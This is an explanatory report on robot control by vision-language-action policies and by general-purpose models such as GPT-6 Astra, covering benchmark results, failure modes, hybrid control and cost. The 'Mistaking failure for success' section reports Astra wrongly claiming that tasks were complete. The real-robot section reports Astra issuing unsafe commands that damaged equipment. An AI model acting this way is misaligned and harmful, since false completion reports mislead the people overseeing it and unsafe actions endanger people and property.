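Zhang and colleagues compared these results with the models' scores on questions about images and found a positive correlation on CALVIN, but no apparent correlation on SimplerEnv or LIBERO. Kosmos-2, the smallest of the nine models, scored highest on SimplerEnv. Many of the differences on SimplerEnv could be due to chance, since each model had only 96 attempts, but the Qwen3-VL models showed no steady gain with size on any of the three benchmarks.

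They also trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL, an earlier model in the same series, on skills that a robot seems to need, such as pointing at a location or judging distances. The training improved these skills. Performance on a test of questions about robot recordings, for example, rose by 60%. Yet none of these versions made a better robot policy on CALVIN than the original, and most were slightly worse.

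Later comparisons mostly found that gains stop early:

- Ye, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StarVLA-α*, trained one policy on several benchmarks at once. Moving from the 2-billion to the 4-billion version of Qwen3-VL raised success by 18.1% on one benchmark and 6.6% on another. The 8-billion version added less than 1%.
- Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization*, found the 2-billion and 4-billion versions about equal, at 93.2% and 92.4% on LIBERO Long and 48.8% and 49.5% on humanoid kitchen tasks.
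- Sun, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an Efficient VLA?*, varied the parts of a VLA separately. Starting the action network from a copy of the backbone's last layers, instead of random parameters, added 7.1 points on LIBERO-Plus. That was over three times the gain from enlarging the language model from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

The evidence from real robots is less rigorous. *GigaBrain-0.7* (August 2026) compares three candidate backbones for its robot model. The version with the largest backbone did best at clearing a desk and picking up fruit, but only the version with the smallest folded a shirt, succeeding in 30% of attempts. The models used different image resolutions, and the paper does not present the comparison as a controlled test of size.

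Some web pretraining still helps a great deal. When Lin and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter network from scratch, its success rate fell from 92.4% to 66.6% on LIBERO Long and from 49.5% to 20.3% on the kitchen tasks. RT-2's ablations showed the same benefit in 2023. But up to about 30 billion parameters, a larger pretrained model often adds little more.

### How the results could fit together

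ScaleVLA's results agree with the earlier studies over most of the sizes they share. On RoboCasa and LIBERO-PRO, Yu and colleagues also found no steady improvement from 2 to 32 billion parameters. The disagreement is mainly about whether this pattern continues up to 552 billion, where the other studies have no data.

Freezing the backbone may explain some of the remaining difference. Training the whole model on robot data can adapt features that are poorly suited to control. When the backbone is frozen, the action network must use the features as they are, so their original quality matters more. Zhang and colleagues found that freezing only the vision encoder, the part that turns an image into tokens, cut a Qwen2.5-VL policy's success on SimplerEnv from 48% to 24%. Yu and colleagues froze the whole backbone. This is a good way to measure what pretraining supplies, but it may make small backbones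 look worse than they would in ordinary use.

The effect of freezing the vision-language backbone depends on how the model was trained before fine-tuning. In *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?*, Chand and Villa Floran (2026) froze the backbone while fine-tuning six VLAs. This severely hurt π0 and π0.5, whose backbones had been trained together with an action expert, but hardly affected NVIDIA's GR00T models.

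Other details of the training can matter even more. Three of the studies tested the 2-billion version of Qwen3-VL on LIBERO Long with full training data:

| Study | Backbone | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Trained | 55.8% |
| Yu and colleagues | Frozen | 77.8% |
| Lin and colleagues | Trained | 93.2% |

Comparing backbones across papers is close to meaningless because the same pretrained model produced results 37 points apart on the same ten tasks, and the highest exceeds ScaleVLA's 90.2%.

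Even within one study, two policies with similar scores on a standard benchmark may perform very differently when the starting positions change. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa et al., 2026) tested π0.5 and another VLA, X-VLA, on LIBERO's Object suite. Both succeeded about 98% of the time from the standard starting positions. From other positions that a third model could usually handle, π0.5 succeeded 89.5% of the time and X-VLA 22.1%.

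Vision may limit robot policies more than language does. The two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL that Zhang and colleagues tested both have a vision encoder of about 0.7 billion parameters, so nearly all the larger model's extra capacity is in its language network. Sun and colleagues found that enlarging the vision encoder raised success by about 1 point per millisecond of added delay, while enlarging the language model raised it by about 0.15.

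Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the vision encoder lacked information needed for control. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL to predict robot actions from real camera images, then froze its vision encoder and turned the model into a policy. The policy scored 45.7% on SimplerEnv if the encoder had been trained during the first stage, but 28.0% if it had been frozen then too, about the same as with no first stage (27.6%). The features an encoder learns for describing images apparently leave out some of the information a robot needs to move.

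A model can find a drawer handle and correctly choose to pull it, yet propose an approach from which the gripper cannot grasp it (*VRBench*, 2026). Ordinary question-answering tests would not reveal this error. VRBench asks for plans that specify the robot's actions, and its scores closely track success in simulated kitchens when every model works with the same low-level policy. A backbone's precision about space and movement, rather than its ability to answer general questions, may therefore predict better control. Lin and colleagues found some support for this when they compared seven kinds of extra training. Practice at locating objects and places in images helped most consistently, although the gains were no more than about 3 points. Extra training in planning lowered success on SimplerEnv by 8 points with one of their two action networks.

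### Fewer demonstrations, or the skill itself?

There is fairly good evidence that better representations reduce the need for demonstrations. Chand and Villa Floran found that π0.5 needed two to five times fewer demonstrations than π0 to adapt to LIBERO, although the two models have similar backbones. The largest differences were on the long tasks. π0.5 had broader training on robot and web data, so the reduction came from what the model had learned rather than from a larger backbone.

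*Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) isolates the contribution of robot data more clearly. It trained a vision-language model further on recordings from many robots, then replaced the action networks used in that training with a new one. Success was 7.6 to 21.4 points higher than with other starting weights for the backbone, using the same new action network, task data and training budget. On a humanoid absent from the earlier recordings, the policy reached 49.5% with a fifth of the demonstrations, slightly above the 47.6% of a GR00T model trained on all of them.

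There is much less evidence that a better backbone provides the skill of moving the arm. ScaleVLA's action network starts with random parameters, so without demonstrations it could not move the arm sensibly, regardless of what the backbone had learned about chargers. Every task in these comparisons came with demonstrations, including over a hundred recordings of the insertion alone. Even so, ScaleVLA failed in 7 of 15 attempts after the researchers moved or rotated the charger or power strip.

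The faster insertions are the most interesting result on this question, because people usually think of aligning a plug as a physical skill. One explanation is that ScaleVLA represented the positions of the plug and socket more precisely, which would let the action network learn more from the same recordings. The backbone might also encode something about how plugs behave on contact, but the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. To find out whether a pretrained model has any movement skill of its own, researchers have to let it choose the motions without training it on the task, as they have done with GPT-6 Astra.

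## Can a general-purpose model control a robot without being fine-tuned for it?

GPT-6 Astra can control a robot for some tasks without being fine-tuned for it. Researchers give it camera images and a tool that moves the robot's gripper to any position the model specifies. The model controls the arm directly, without a separate trained robot policy. Earlier general-purpose models rarely completed a task this way.

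### What earlier models could do

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026), published two months before Astra's release, reports tests of language models from Anthropic and other companies on a simulated arm in LIBERO's kitchen scenes. After every movement, the model received images and the gripper's force-sensor readings, then output seven numbers that moved the end-effector. The simulator paused while the model computed its answer. Success rates ranged from 0% to 5.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did best. Newer models were better than older ones at reaching and touching the right object, but they seldom completed the task.

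One experiment suggests that Mythos Preview needed precise distances more than a better plan. The team added a cursor that the model could move across the gripper camera's picture to find out which object was under it and how far away that object was. The model's success rate on ten tasks rose from 6% to 32%. Depth maps and colored outlines of the objects hardly helped, although they contain similar information.

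An earlier result supports the same conclusion. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (Tsui, Fang and Hwu, January 2026) reported that an agent built on Claude completed 84.9% of LIBERO's tasks. The agent had access to the simulator's internal state, which presumably includes the exact position of every object.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, it showed detailed 3D models that Astra had made, including a house and a car's transmission. According to Williams, this jump in spatial reasoning made people wonder whether Astra could control robots. The following week, an OpenAI employee connected Astra to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes, and by its fifth attempt it had painted a good copy of a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge.

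### One turn of the control loop

The first large test used RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for a robot with two arms. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, began each attempt by sending Astra a description of the robot and the task. The description of the robot covered facts that RT-2 had to learn from demonstrations, such as the direction of each axis, the height of the table and how far the arms reach. The model and the robot then repeated four steps:

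1. The model receives pictures from a head camera and two wrist cameras, the positions of both grippers, the joint angles, and the number of simulation steps left.
2. It outputs targets for any of 14 numbers. Each arm has three numbers for position, three for rotation and one for how far the gripper opens. The model adds a short note on what it sees and why it is making the move.
3. Conventional software, with no learned components, checks that the arm can reach the target, plans a path for the joints and executes it at 25 commands a second.
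4. The next set of pictures arrives, together with the distance between the requested position and the actual one.

The model's input keeps all earlier text, including the notes, but only the images from the last two turns. It contains no depth measurements or object positions, so the model has to estimate distances from ordinary images.

Suppose the instruction is to pick up a pair of scissors. The right gripper is open, at a height of 1.07 m in the simulator's coordinates, and the wrist camera shows the hinge slightly to the right of the fingers. (The numbers in this example are illustrative.) The model outputs a target height of 0.90 m and a position 3 cm further right, and leaves out the other 12 numbers, which keep their current values. The software accepts the target and moves the gripper about 17 cm. If the move takes two seconds, the arm receives 50 commands, none of which the model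 wrote. The next observation shows that the hinge is between the fingers and that the gripper stopped 20 mm from its target.

The model can now correct the error, lower the gripper further and close it. In one published transcript, Astra then lifted a pair of scissors a few millimeters to check its grip before raising them the required 10 cm. If it had commanded a height below 0.7 m, the software would have returned an error and not moved the arm.

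RT-2's example command moved the gripper about 7 mm, and its next command followed within a second. Astra makes far fewer and larger moves, with a limit of 100 model calls per attempt.

### Results on RoboDojo

Astra succeeded in 472 of 2,100 attempts (22.48%), a higher rate than any of the 40 trained policies on RoboDojo's public leaderboard at the time. The best of them, DM0.5 from the company Dexmal, averaged 19.34%. Zhang and colleagues also tested the earlier OpenAI model GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-Flash, which made only 10 attempts per task instead of 50. The table gives success rates in percent, and the average weights RoboDojo's five categories equally.

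| System | Average | Generalization | Precision | Long tasks | Memory | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 22.5 | 30.5 | 4.0 | 8.3 | 38.7 | 31.0 |
| DM0.5 | 19.3 | 11.0 | 16.8 | 19.5 | 47.4 | 2.1 |
| GalaxeaVLA (G0.5) | 14.9 | 12.8 | 20.4 | 32.3 | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| π0.5 | 6.9 | 8.2 | 5.5 | 14.7 | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-Flash | 1.9 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

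Astra ranks first because of its score in the Open category. According to *RoboDojo* (2026), the paper that introduces the benchmark, the eight Open tasks have new specifications, but the skills they require appear in the training data in other contexts. No trained policy reached 5% on these tasks. Even DeepSeek-Flash scored 6.3%, though that represents only five successes. Averaged over the other four categories, DM0.5 would lead Astra by 23.7% to 20.4%.

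Some of Astra's best results came on tasks that depend on reasoning. It arranged digits to make the largest number in 60% of attempts, compared with 4.7% for the best trained policy, and solved equations with blocks in 40%, where every trained policy scored zero. It also pushed a T-shaped block into place in 60% of attempts, compared with 0.7% for the best trained policy. That task requires anticipating how the block will turn when the gripper pushes one side of it, not solving a puzzle in words. Astra earned more partial credit for folding clothes than any of the four strongest trained policies, but did far worse than they did on tasks such as inserting tubes and building a tower.

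GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-Flash had the same setup as Astra, including the tools, descriptions and software for planning joint movements, so the setup alone can't explain Astra's success. Something about the model accounts for the difference in results.

Astra led the leaderboard only briefly. By October, a hybrid system that combined Astra with π0.5 and notes drawn from demonstrations had reached 49.17%.

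### A benchmark without training data

RoboDojo's trained policies had learned from demonstrations of many of its tasks, while the general-purpose model had not. RoboLab, another simulated benchmark, provides no training data. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) tested Astra on ten RoboLab tasks, with five attempts at each. Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts under direct control. π0.5, which had learned from the DROID recordings of a real robot arm, succeeded in 18, and two other trained policies succeeded in 18 and 17.

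This is the clearest evidence that a general-purpose model can beat robot policies when neither has practiced the task. However, most of the ten tasks involve picking up an object with one arm and placing it elsewhere. On ten RoboDojo tasks, which require two arms and more careful contact, the same team's version of Astra succeeded in 13 of 50 attempts.

### Upside-down pictures and reversed axes

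New camera angles caused many of the trained policies' failures on LIBERO-Plus. Zhang and colleagues tested whether Astra could adjust to such changes. They took eight starting layouts of a pickup task that Astra could already solve and altered the pictures, the movements or the coordinates without telling it what they had changed.

| What changed | Successes out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| All pictures upside down | 8 |
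| All pictures mirrored left to right | 6 |
| No head camera | 6 |
| Right wrist camera only | 3 |
| Random error in every movement, 10 cm on average | 3 |
| Coordinate axes reversed | 4 |

With the axes reversed, the model had to write a height of 0.9 m as −0.9. In one of the successful attempts, Astra sent the gripper the wrong way on its fourth call. It then identified the near edge of the table in the wrist camera's image and wrote that "the forward/back estimate was reversed". The software rejected its next target as unreachable, but after several more corrections Astra lifted the scissors on call 19.

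The tool's description listed the reversed limits, which gave Astra a clue, so the test does not prove that it worked out the new coordinates unaided. Eight attempts per condition are too few to rank the conditions, and nobody tested a trained policy under the same changes. Still, the transcript shows a correction that would be difficult for a policy with a fixed link between image and movement. Astra could write out its assumption about direction, compare it with the camera image, and change it within the same attempt.

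### How other general-purpose models compare

Two later studies add to the evidence from Astra. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in October on RoboColiseum, a simulated benchmark that gives partial credit for completed steps. *ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in November on 48 simulated scenes and counted only complete successes. The table gives both sets of results in percent. The bottom row shows the highest score among the trained policies listed in each study.

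| Model | RoboColiseum: following instructions | RoboColiseum: general manipulation | ManipScope: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.4 | 45.9 | 76.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Not tested | Not tested | 75.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.5 | 40.0 | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.6 | 46.7 | 62.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 85.9 | 38.8 | 29.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Not tested | Not tested | 24.4 |
| Best trained policy | 89.6 | 66.1 | 42.3 |

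On RoboColiseum, Opus 5.5 did about as well as Astra. All four general-purpose models scored lower than every listed policy on general manipulation, which includes pouring, scooping and using two arms together. On ManipScope, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded no more often than GPT-6 Astra but needed 16 calls per attempt instead of 25. Neither study tested Claude Fable 5.2.

ManipScope also includes a stricter test of the earlier question about asking for the plate. Li and colleagues restarted each scene several times, named a different object in each instruction, and counted the scenes in which the robot went for the right object every time. Ten trained policies succeeded in 39 of 1,000 scenes (3.9%), while choosing at random would have succeeded in 16%. An agent built on GPT-6 succeeded in 44 of 50 (88%).

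Each block task used to train the policies had a single goal, a weakness shared by most of LIBERO's suites, so the policies could have learned to ignore instructions. Astra had not learned to do this. These results are the strongest so far on the first of the three questions, whether web knowledge helps a robot choose what to do, but they compare whole systems and not just their pretraining.

### Why some reports give far higher figures

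*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) puts Astra's success rate on RoboDojo at 81.9%. To get this result, the researchers changed two conditions.

First, the team let Astra study RoboDojo's training demonstrations before the test. For each task, Astra put together a package containing guidance, stored grasps and trajectories, reference pictures, ways to recover from mistakes, and Python programs for adapting a stored movement to a new scene. The team then froze the package and supplied it in every attempt. This is in-context learning, because the model's weights did not change. Second, the team allowed up to ten times as many simulation steps as RoboDojo's rules permit.

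The extra steps seem to have mattered more than the notes. In a separate comparison, the notes raised Astra's success rate from 15.56% to 29.67%. In the main experiments, which all used notes, the longer step limit roughly tripled success. Astra often detects a failed grasp and tries again, and the normal limit can end an attempt before a later try works. The simulator also stops an attempt as soon as the task is complete, so the model can succeed without detecting that it has finished. The published results for other systems all used the normal limit, so nobody knows how much a trained policy would gain from the longer one.

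With the notes, Astra did worst in RoboDojo's Open category, which has no demonstrations of its own. Open had been one of its best categories when Zhang and colleagues tested it without the notes. Much of the 81.9% therefore depends on information from robot demonstrations, which the model read rather than trained on.

A single demonstration had the opposite effect. Zhang and colleagues gave Astra one recorded solution from a different layout of the same task, either as images with gripper positions or as a description in words. They compared the results with 340 earlier attempts at the same tasks and layouts.

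| What Astra received | Success |
|---|---|
| No demonstration | 22.9% |
| Images and gripper positions | 17.9% |
| Description in words | 12.9% |

The drop in successes with images could be due to chance. With images, 31 failures became successes and 48 successes became failures, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time if demonstrations made no difference. With the description in words, 18 failures became successes and 52 successes became failures, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. On the 15 tasks that Astra had never solved in these layouts, images produced two successes in 150 attempts, and descriptions produced none.

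Astra may have copied positions that were right for the demonstrated layout but wrong for the new one. The larger packages might avoid this mistake because they draw on many demonstrations and include programs for adjusting a movement. In one task for two robot hands, Astra corrected a stored movement for a workspace 4 to 5 cm higher or lower than in the demonstration. Neither study tested this explanation directly, and the packages differed from the single demonstrations in many other ways.

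Astra's results without demonstrations also vary between studies. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reported 26.92% on RoboDojo with a different set of tools, including one that lets the model check whether the task is complete. The other two studies reported 22.48% and 15.56%, so a difference of several points between reports may come from the interface.

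### Was the comparison with trained policies fair?

In the RoboDojo study, every general-purpose model received a short "task recipe" from the benchmark's documentation. The recipe described the task and the stages that earn partial credit, but didn't give a sequence of actions. The trained policies received only the ordinary instruction. A recipe could help when the instruction leaves out a requirement, such as how high to lift an object. But GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-Flash had the same recipes and almost always failed, so the recipes alone were not enough to produce Astra's result. The trained policies also had an advantage, because they had learned from demonstrations that Astra never received.

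Zhang and colleagues ran each model only once on the benchmark and took the policies' scores from the leaderboard. The lead of 3.14 percentage points over DM0.5 is therefore less certain than the much larger gap between Astra and GPT-5.5.

All the rankings above come from simulation, which seems to be a reasonable guide to success on real robots, at least when researchers carefully match the simulation to the real setup. For *LLM4Robot-Bench*, Yu, Meng and colleagues (2026) built simulated and real versions of 16 household tasks and gave Astra three attempts at each version. Astra had the same number of successes in both versions of ten tasks, and the numbers differed by one on the other six. *RoboColiseum* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 between simulated and real scores across 22 combinations of robot and task. NVIDIA reports that RoboLab ranks policies much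 as RoboArena, a real-world benchmark, does.

Astra's simplest skill, picking up and placing rigid objects, also works on real arms. In the study that reported 81.9% success in simulation, it succeeded in 17 of 18 real attempts without demonstrations. But a simulated success rate doesn't measure how long the model takes or the damage a bad movement can do. Zhang and colleagues stopped their own hardware trials after Astra broke equipment.

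### How much of this came from web data?

Even the zero-shot tests used a model whose original training may have included robot data. Outside researchers cannot inspect that training, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how much RoboDojo-related material it included. The RoboDojo paper appeared in July 2026, two months before Astra's release. Tests of the finished model cannot show which of its abilities came from web pages, robot recordings, simulators or 3D modeling exercises.

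Anthropic's results are much weaker but easier to interpret. Berman and colleagues describe their model as a "general-purpose chat model with no robotics training", and it can occasionally put a plate on a stove. If that description is accurate, even a 5.5% success rate shows that some ability to direct an arm can arise without training on robot control, although the model's training text will still have included a great deal about robots.

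Web data alone probably doesn't explain Astra's success, because GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-Flash failed even though they presumably also learned from vast amounts of text and images. Astra may have learned from better data, or its later training may have improved its spatial reasoning or its ability to correct mistakes. Spatial precision is a plausible explanation because better information about positions raised Mythos Preview's success rate fivefold in the cursor experiment. No published experiment has varied Astra's training to test these explanations.

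RT-2 could not perform a movement it had never practiced. Astra was given no demonstration of pushing the T-shaped block into place, but it did so by choosing where the gripper should go next, while conventional software handled the joint movements. In the study that reported the 81.9% result, Astra's success rate without notes fell from 15.56% to 9.72% when it had to specify joint angles instead. Astra seems to use its knowledge more easily when choosing gripper positions than when choosing joint angles. The 14 numbers it controls in RoboDojo include no forces, so it can affect how hard the gripper presses only through the positions it chooses.

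## Where does a general-purpose model fail when it moves a robot?

When GPT-6 Astra fails at a task, the robot has usually reached the right object. Most failures happen on contact, when the gripper closes slightly to one side, a part doesn't line up with its hole, or an object slips.

In *AgentRoboCritic*, Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026) examined individual movements across 12 benchmarks. Astra stated the purpose of each movement, and a separate run of Astra judged whether it had worked by comparing images from before and after. The robot acted on the wrong object or in the wrong order in only 0.2% of the failed movements. On 400 movements that people also labeled, Astra's judgments matched theirs 79% of the time on success and 81% on the type of failure.

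The 0.2% includes only movements that contradicted Astra's stated purpose, so it leaves out cases where the stated purpose was to pick up the wrong object. Those cases are probably uncommon too, since Astra followed instructions almost perfectly on RoboColiseum.

Failed grasps were the most common problem on nine of the ten benchmarks without touch sensing. Three in five of these failures happened as the gripper closed, often because it pinched only a rim or closed just above the object. Astra often recovered from such mistakes, and about half of its successful attempts included at least one failed movement. But it recovered from only about one in three alignment failures, and giving it more moves didn't help.

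### Towers, tubes and plugs

On eight of RoboDojo's 42 simulated tasks, Astra succeeded less than 5% of the time while at least one trained policy succeeded more than 20% of the time. The table gives the success rates, in percent, that Zhang and colleagues report for these tasks.

| Task | Astra | Best trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete a set of mahjong tiles | 0 | 90.0 |
| Build a tower | 2.0 | 78.7 |
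| Insert tubes into a rack | 0 | 59.3 |
| Play tic-tac-toe | 0 | 58.7 |
| Pour balls into a vase | 4.0 | 46.0 |
| Pour liquid into a cup | 4.0 | 42.0 |
| Store a laptop and headphones | 0 | 22.7 |
| Fill a pen holder | 0 | 22.0 |

The best policy differs by task, so no single policy achieves all the scores in the right-hand column. The gaps are still very large, and two of the tasks are games in which choosing a move should be easy for Astra. In one mahjong attempt, it picked the tile that matched its opponent's play, but it failed to complete the task in all 50 attempts.

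In one attempt at building a tower, Astra knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next one. It had a target for the gripper but didn't allow for what the arm would hit on the way. In a tube-insertion attempt, the tube in the gripper blocked the camera's view of the rack, so Astra moved its idle arm until that arm's wrist camera could see the rack, a tactic suggested in the prompt. That attempt still failed, as did the other 49.

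In tests with plugs, Astra's success depended on whether it had to complete the last step, pushing the plug in. In LLM4Robot-Bench, Yu and colleagues' set of paired real and simulated household tasks, a real robot controlled by Astra lined up a charger's prongs with a socket in all three attempts. The task ended there, and people judged the alignment by eye. When other researchers asked Astra to push a plug in, it failed in all 11 attempts on three robots.

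### Contact and force

Yu and colleagues sorted their 16 tasks by the kind of contact they require. The five simplest involve choosing where to grip an object and lining it up with something. Another seven also require controlling force while the contact stays the same, as in pulling a drawer. The last four require the robot to let go and make contact again partway through, as in unscrewing a bottle cap with a gripper that cannot turn far enough in one go.

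| What the task requires | Real robot | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Grip and alignment | 12 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Also controlling force | 10 of 21 | 10 of 21 |
| Also changing contact partway through | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Results varied widely between tasks despite the steady decline. On the real robot, Astra poured marbles and handled orange segments without damaging them in every attempt, but it never lifted a piece of jelly or pulled the cap off a marker. It also never hung a hat on a rack, which was one of the five simplest tasks. The hat's opening has to face the right branch, which is mainly a problem of spatial reasoning. With three attempts per task, the results for any one task are rough, but bad luck is unlikely to explain why all 24 attempts at the last group failed.

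The failures in that group usually came after some progress. For example, the gripper reached the bottle cap, then slipped or dropped it. In a separate trial with two blocks beside the dustpan, Astra swept both in. With three scattered blocks, it had to choose a new place to push after every stroke and didn't finish.

The arms had no force sensors, so Astra had to estimate how hard the fingers were pressing from images and joint positions.

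### Moving objects, two arms and fingers

In one RoboDojo task, Astra has to pick up the object on a conveyor belt that matches a picture. It averaged 4 points out of 100, and in one recorded attempt the gripper missed the moving target. Astra gets no new images until a move is over, so it cannot adjust during the move. The four strongest trained policies all scored zero on this task. Astra doesn't always fail with moving objects, however, and averaged 62 on another conveyor task.

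The evidence on two-arm coordination is also mixed. On RoboDojo's block-sweeping task, Astra averaged 4 points out of 100, as did the best of the four strongest policies. In one recorded attempt, Astra failed to pass an object from one hand to the other. On RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated two-arm tasks, Zhou and colleagues included demonstrations in Astra's input and measured 76% success, compared with 66.8% for the best trained policy in their comparison.

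Finger control is a clearer weakness. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, Astra averaged 16.6 points out of 100 on ten simulated tasks for robot hands with many joints. The Galbot Team, which ran the study, also placed objects in a simulated hand and asked Astra to keep them turning at a steady speed. The team compared Astra with policies trained for each task by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error.

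Both kinds of controller kept hold of a rectangular block in all five runs, but the trained policy kept it close to the moving target angle 63.5% of the time and Astra 4.4%. To keep an object turning, some fingers have to let go and reposition while the others support it. Astra mostly kept the same grip, so the block didn't fall but also didn't turn fast enough.

### Walking

The Galbot Team tested walking by having Astra plan the whole-body motion of a simulated humanoid. For every half-second of movement, the model had to output 1,625 numbers describing the body's height, tilt and speed and the positions and speeds of 29 joints. A trained controller then tried to follow the plan.

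Astra fell in its first attempt after getting about 1.6 m closer to the goal. It made almost no progress in the next three attempts. For the fifth, the researchers also gave it a recording of walking. It stayed upright for 30 seconds but stopped 6.5 m short of the goal, before reaching the main obstacles. PASSAGE, a trained motion planner, reached the goal in 13 seconds.

Astra did much better when it chose only a speed and direction while trained controllers moved the legs. This way, it passed the target score on a simulated walking test. On a real humanoid, it turned, approached a target and stopped in all three attempts.

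### Mistaking failure for success

Astra sometimes continues as if a failed step had worked. Du and colleagues found that in 9.5% of its grasp failures, it continued the lifting or carrying motion after losing the object.

It can also wrongly judge that a task is finished. In one of the Galbot Team's tests, it reported that it had placed an egg upright when the egg was lying on its side. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, by the Joint Research Team, describes a similar mistake with a mug. Because the handle overlapped a peg in the head camera's image, Astra treated the mug as hung. It did not check that the peg went through the handle, and the mug ended up on the table.

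Simulators that end an attempt as soon as it succeeds partly hide a model's weakness at recognizing when a task is finished. A robot in a kitchen gets no such stop signal, so it could stop too early or keep adjusting something it has already done correctly.

### Letting a trained policy do most of the moving

Hybrid control combines Astra with a learned motion policy. In the Galbot Team's version, π0.5 proposes a sequence of 50 commands. Astra can run up to the first 15 or replace the proposal with its own short correction. On ten RoboDojo tasks, this raised success from 13 of 50 attempts (26%) with Astra alone to 24 of 50 (48%). π0.5 supplied 85.6% of the executed steps.

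The table shows average scores out of 100, including credit for partial progress, on six of the ten tasks. The π0.5 scores come from RoboDojo's published results.

| Task | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a tower | 37.7 | 12 | 64 |
| Fold clothes | 29.1 | 40 | 100 |
| Put bottles in a bin | 79.9 | 36 | 100 |
| Imitate a sorting sequence | 1.6 | 0 | 53 |
| Classify objects | 24.7 | 100 | 71 |
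| Classify objects by spoken-style instruction | 0.6 | 60 | 38 |

Each of Astra's scores comes from only five attempts. The real gain in imitating a sequence is probably smaller than the apparent rise from 0 to 53, because Zhang and colleagues found that Astra alone succeeded at that task in 36% of 50 attempts.

The results were similar on the ten dexterous tasks. π0.5 alone averaged 44.2 points after training on 100 demonstrations per task, and the hybrid averaged 61.6, although Astra supplied only 12% of the steps. The hybrid scored at least as well as π0.5 on every task. Most of Astra's corrections were for missed grasps, dropped objects and failed placements.

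Astra seems to help more by checking movements as they happen than by planning. The Joint Research Team compared several ways of combining Astra with π0.5 on RoboDojo.

| Arrangement | Success | Astra tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% | None |
| Astra sets subgoals, π0.5 acts without review | 5.8% | 0.4 |
| Astra alone | 15.6% | 2.6 |
| Astra reviews each proposed movement | 23.6% | 7.7 |
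| Astra reviews four proposed movements at a time | 25.8% | 2.8 |
| Astra reviews movements and has notes from demonstrations | 54.2% | 19.3 |

The second arrangement, which resembles SayCan's, did no better than π0.5 alone. Performance improved when Astra could look at a proposed movement and change it before the robot acted.

Direct control did better on tasks for which π0.5 had no suitable training. On the ten RoboLab tasks, Astra alone succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts, and the hybrid succeeded in 46. The Galbot Team found the same pattern in simulated kitchens, with 25 attempts in each of three groups of tasks.

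| Kitchen tasks | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps that π0.5 had practiced | 13 | 7 | 13 |
| Combinations that π0.5 had practiced | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| New combinations | 1 | 14 | 9 |

Over all 75 attempts, the hybrid succeeded 29 times and Astra alone 25 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Astra's supervision can also spoil a movement that would have worked. π0.5 alone succeeded in three of five attempts at placing a mug in a coffee machine, while both versions with Astra failed every time.

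### Hours of computing for seconds of movement

The 30-second walking attempt required 250 calls to Astra, averaging 39.86 seconds each. The calls took about 2.8 hours in total, more than 330 times as long as the movement. The simulator paused during every call, but a real robot that lost its balance would hit the floor long before the next answer arrived.

General-purpose models are also slow at arm tasks. Zhou and colleagues measured an average of 28 minutes per RoboDojo attempt, more than ten times as long as a family of trained policies. The Joint Research Team reports an average of 55 minutes of computing for tasks whose normal limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of motion.

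The Joint Research Team built a simulated apartment in which the clock keeps running while the model decides what to do. Astra watched an egg in a pan and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. The decision took eight seconds, and the robot didn't turn off the burner until about 90 seconds after the egg had set, by which time the egg had charred. This is one illustrative run without a success rate, but this kind of failure wouldn't appear in a paused simulator.

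The Galbot Team's 50 RoboDojo attempts used 1,132.3 million tokens under direct control and 624.8 million under hybrid control. Almost all of these were cached input, meaning earlier text and images that the model could reuse at a lower price. The Joint Research Team estimates that this kind of use costs about one dollar per million tokens. At that rate, an attempt costs about $23 with direct control and $12 with the hybrid. The hybrid also succeeds more often, so each success costs about $26, compared with about $87 under direct control.

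Adding a trained policy doesn't always reduce the number of calls to Astra. In the kitchen tests, the hybrid made 8,941 calls, compared with 7,910 under direct control. π0.5 did much of the moving, but Astra still had to review its proposals.

### What happened on real robots

Zhang and colleagues stopped their tests on real robots because Astra repeatedly issued unsafe commands, some of which damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. They kept recordings of 33 attempts at 12 tasks. Only one attempt, at stacking bowls, succeeded completely. The recordings are a selected sample, so 1 in 33 is not a reliable estimate of Astra's success rate.

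The Joint Research Team had better results with eight robot configurations: three single arms, a pair of arms with grippers, a pair with dexterous hands, two wheeled robots and a humanoid. Astra received no demonstrations, but people wrote instructions for it about each robot and its limits, sometimes including where to grip. An operator held an emergency stop.

| Task | Successes |
|---|---|
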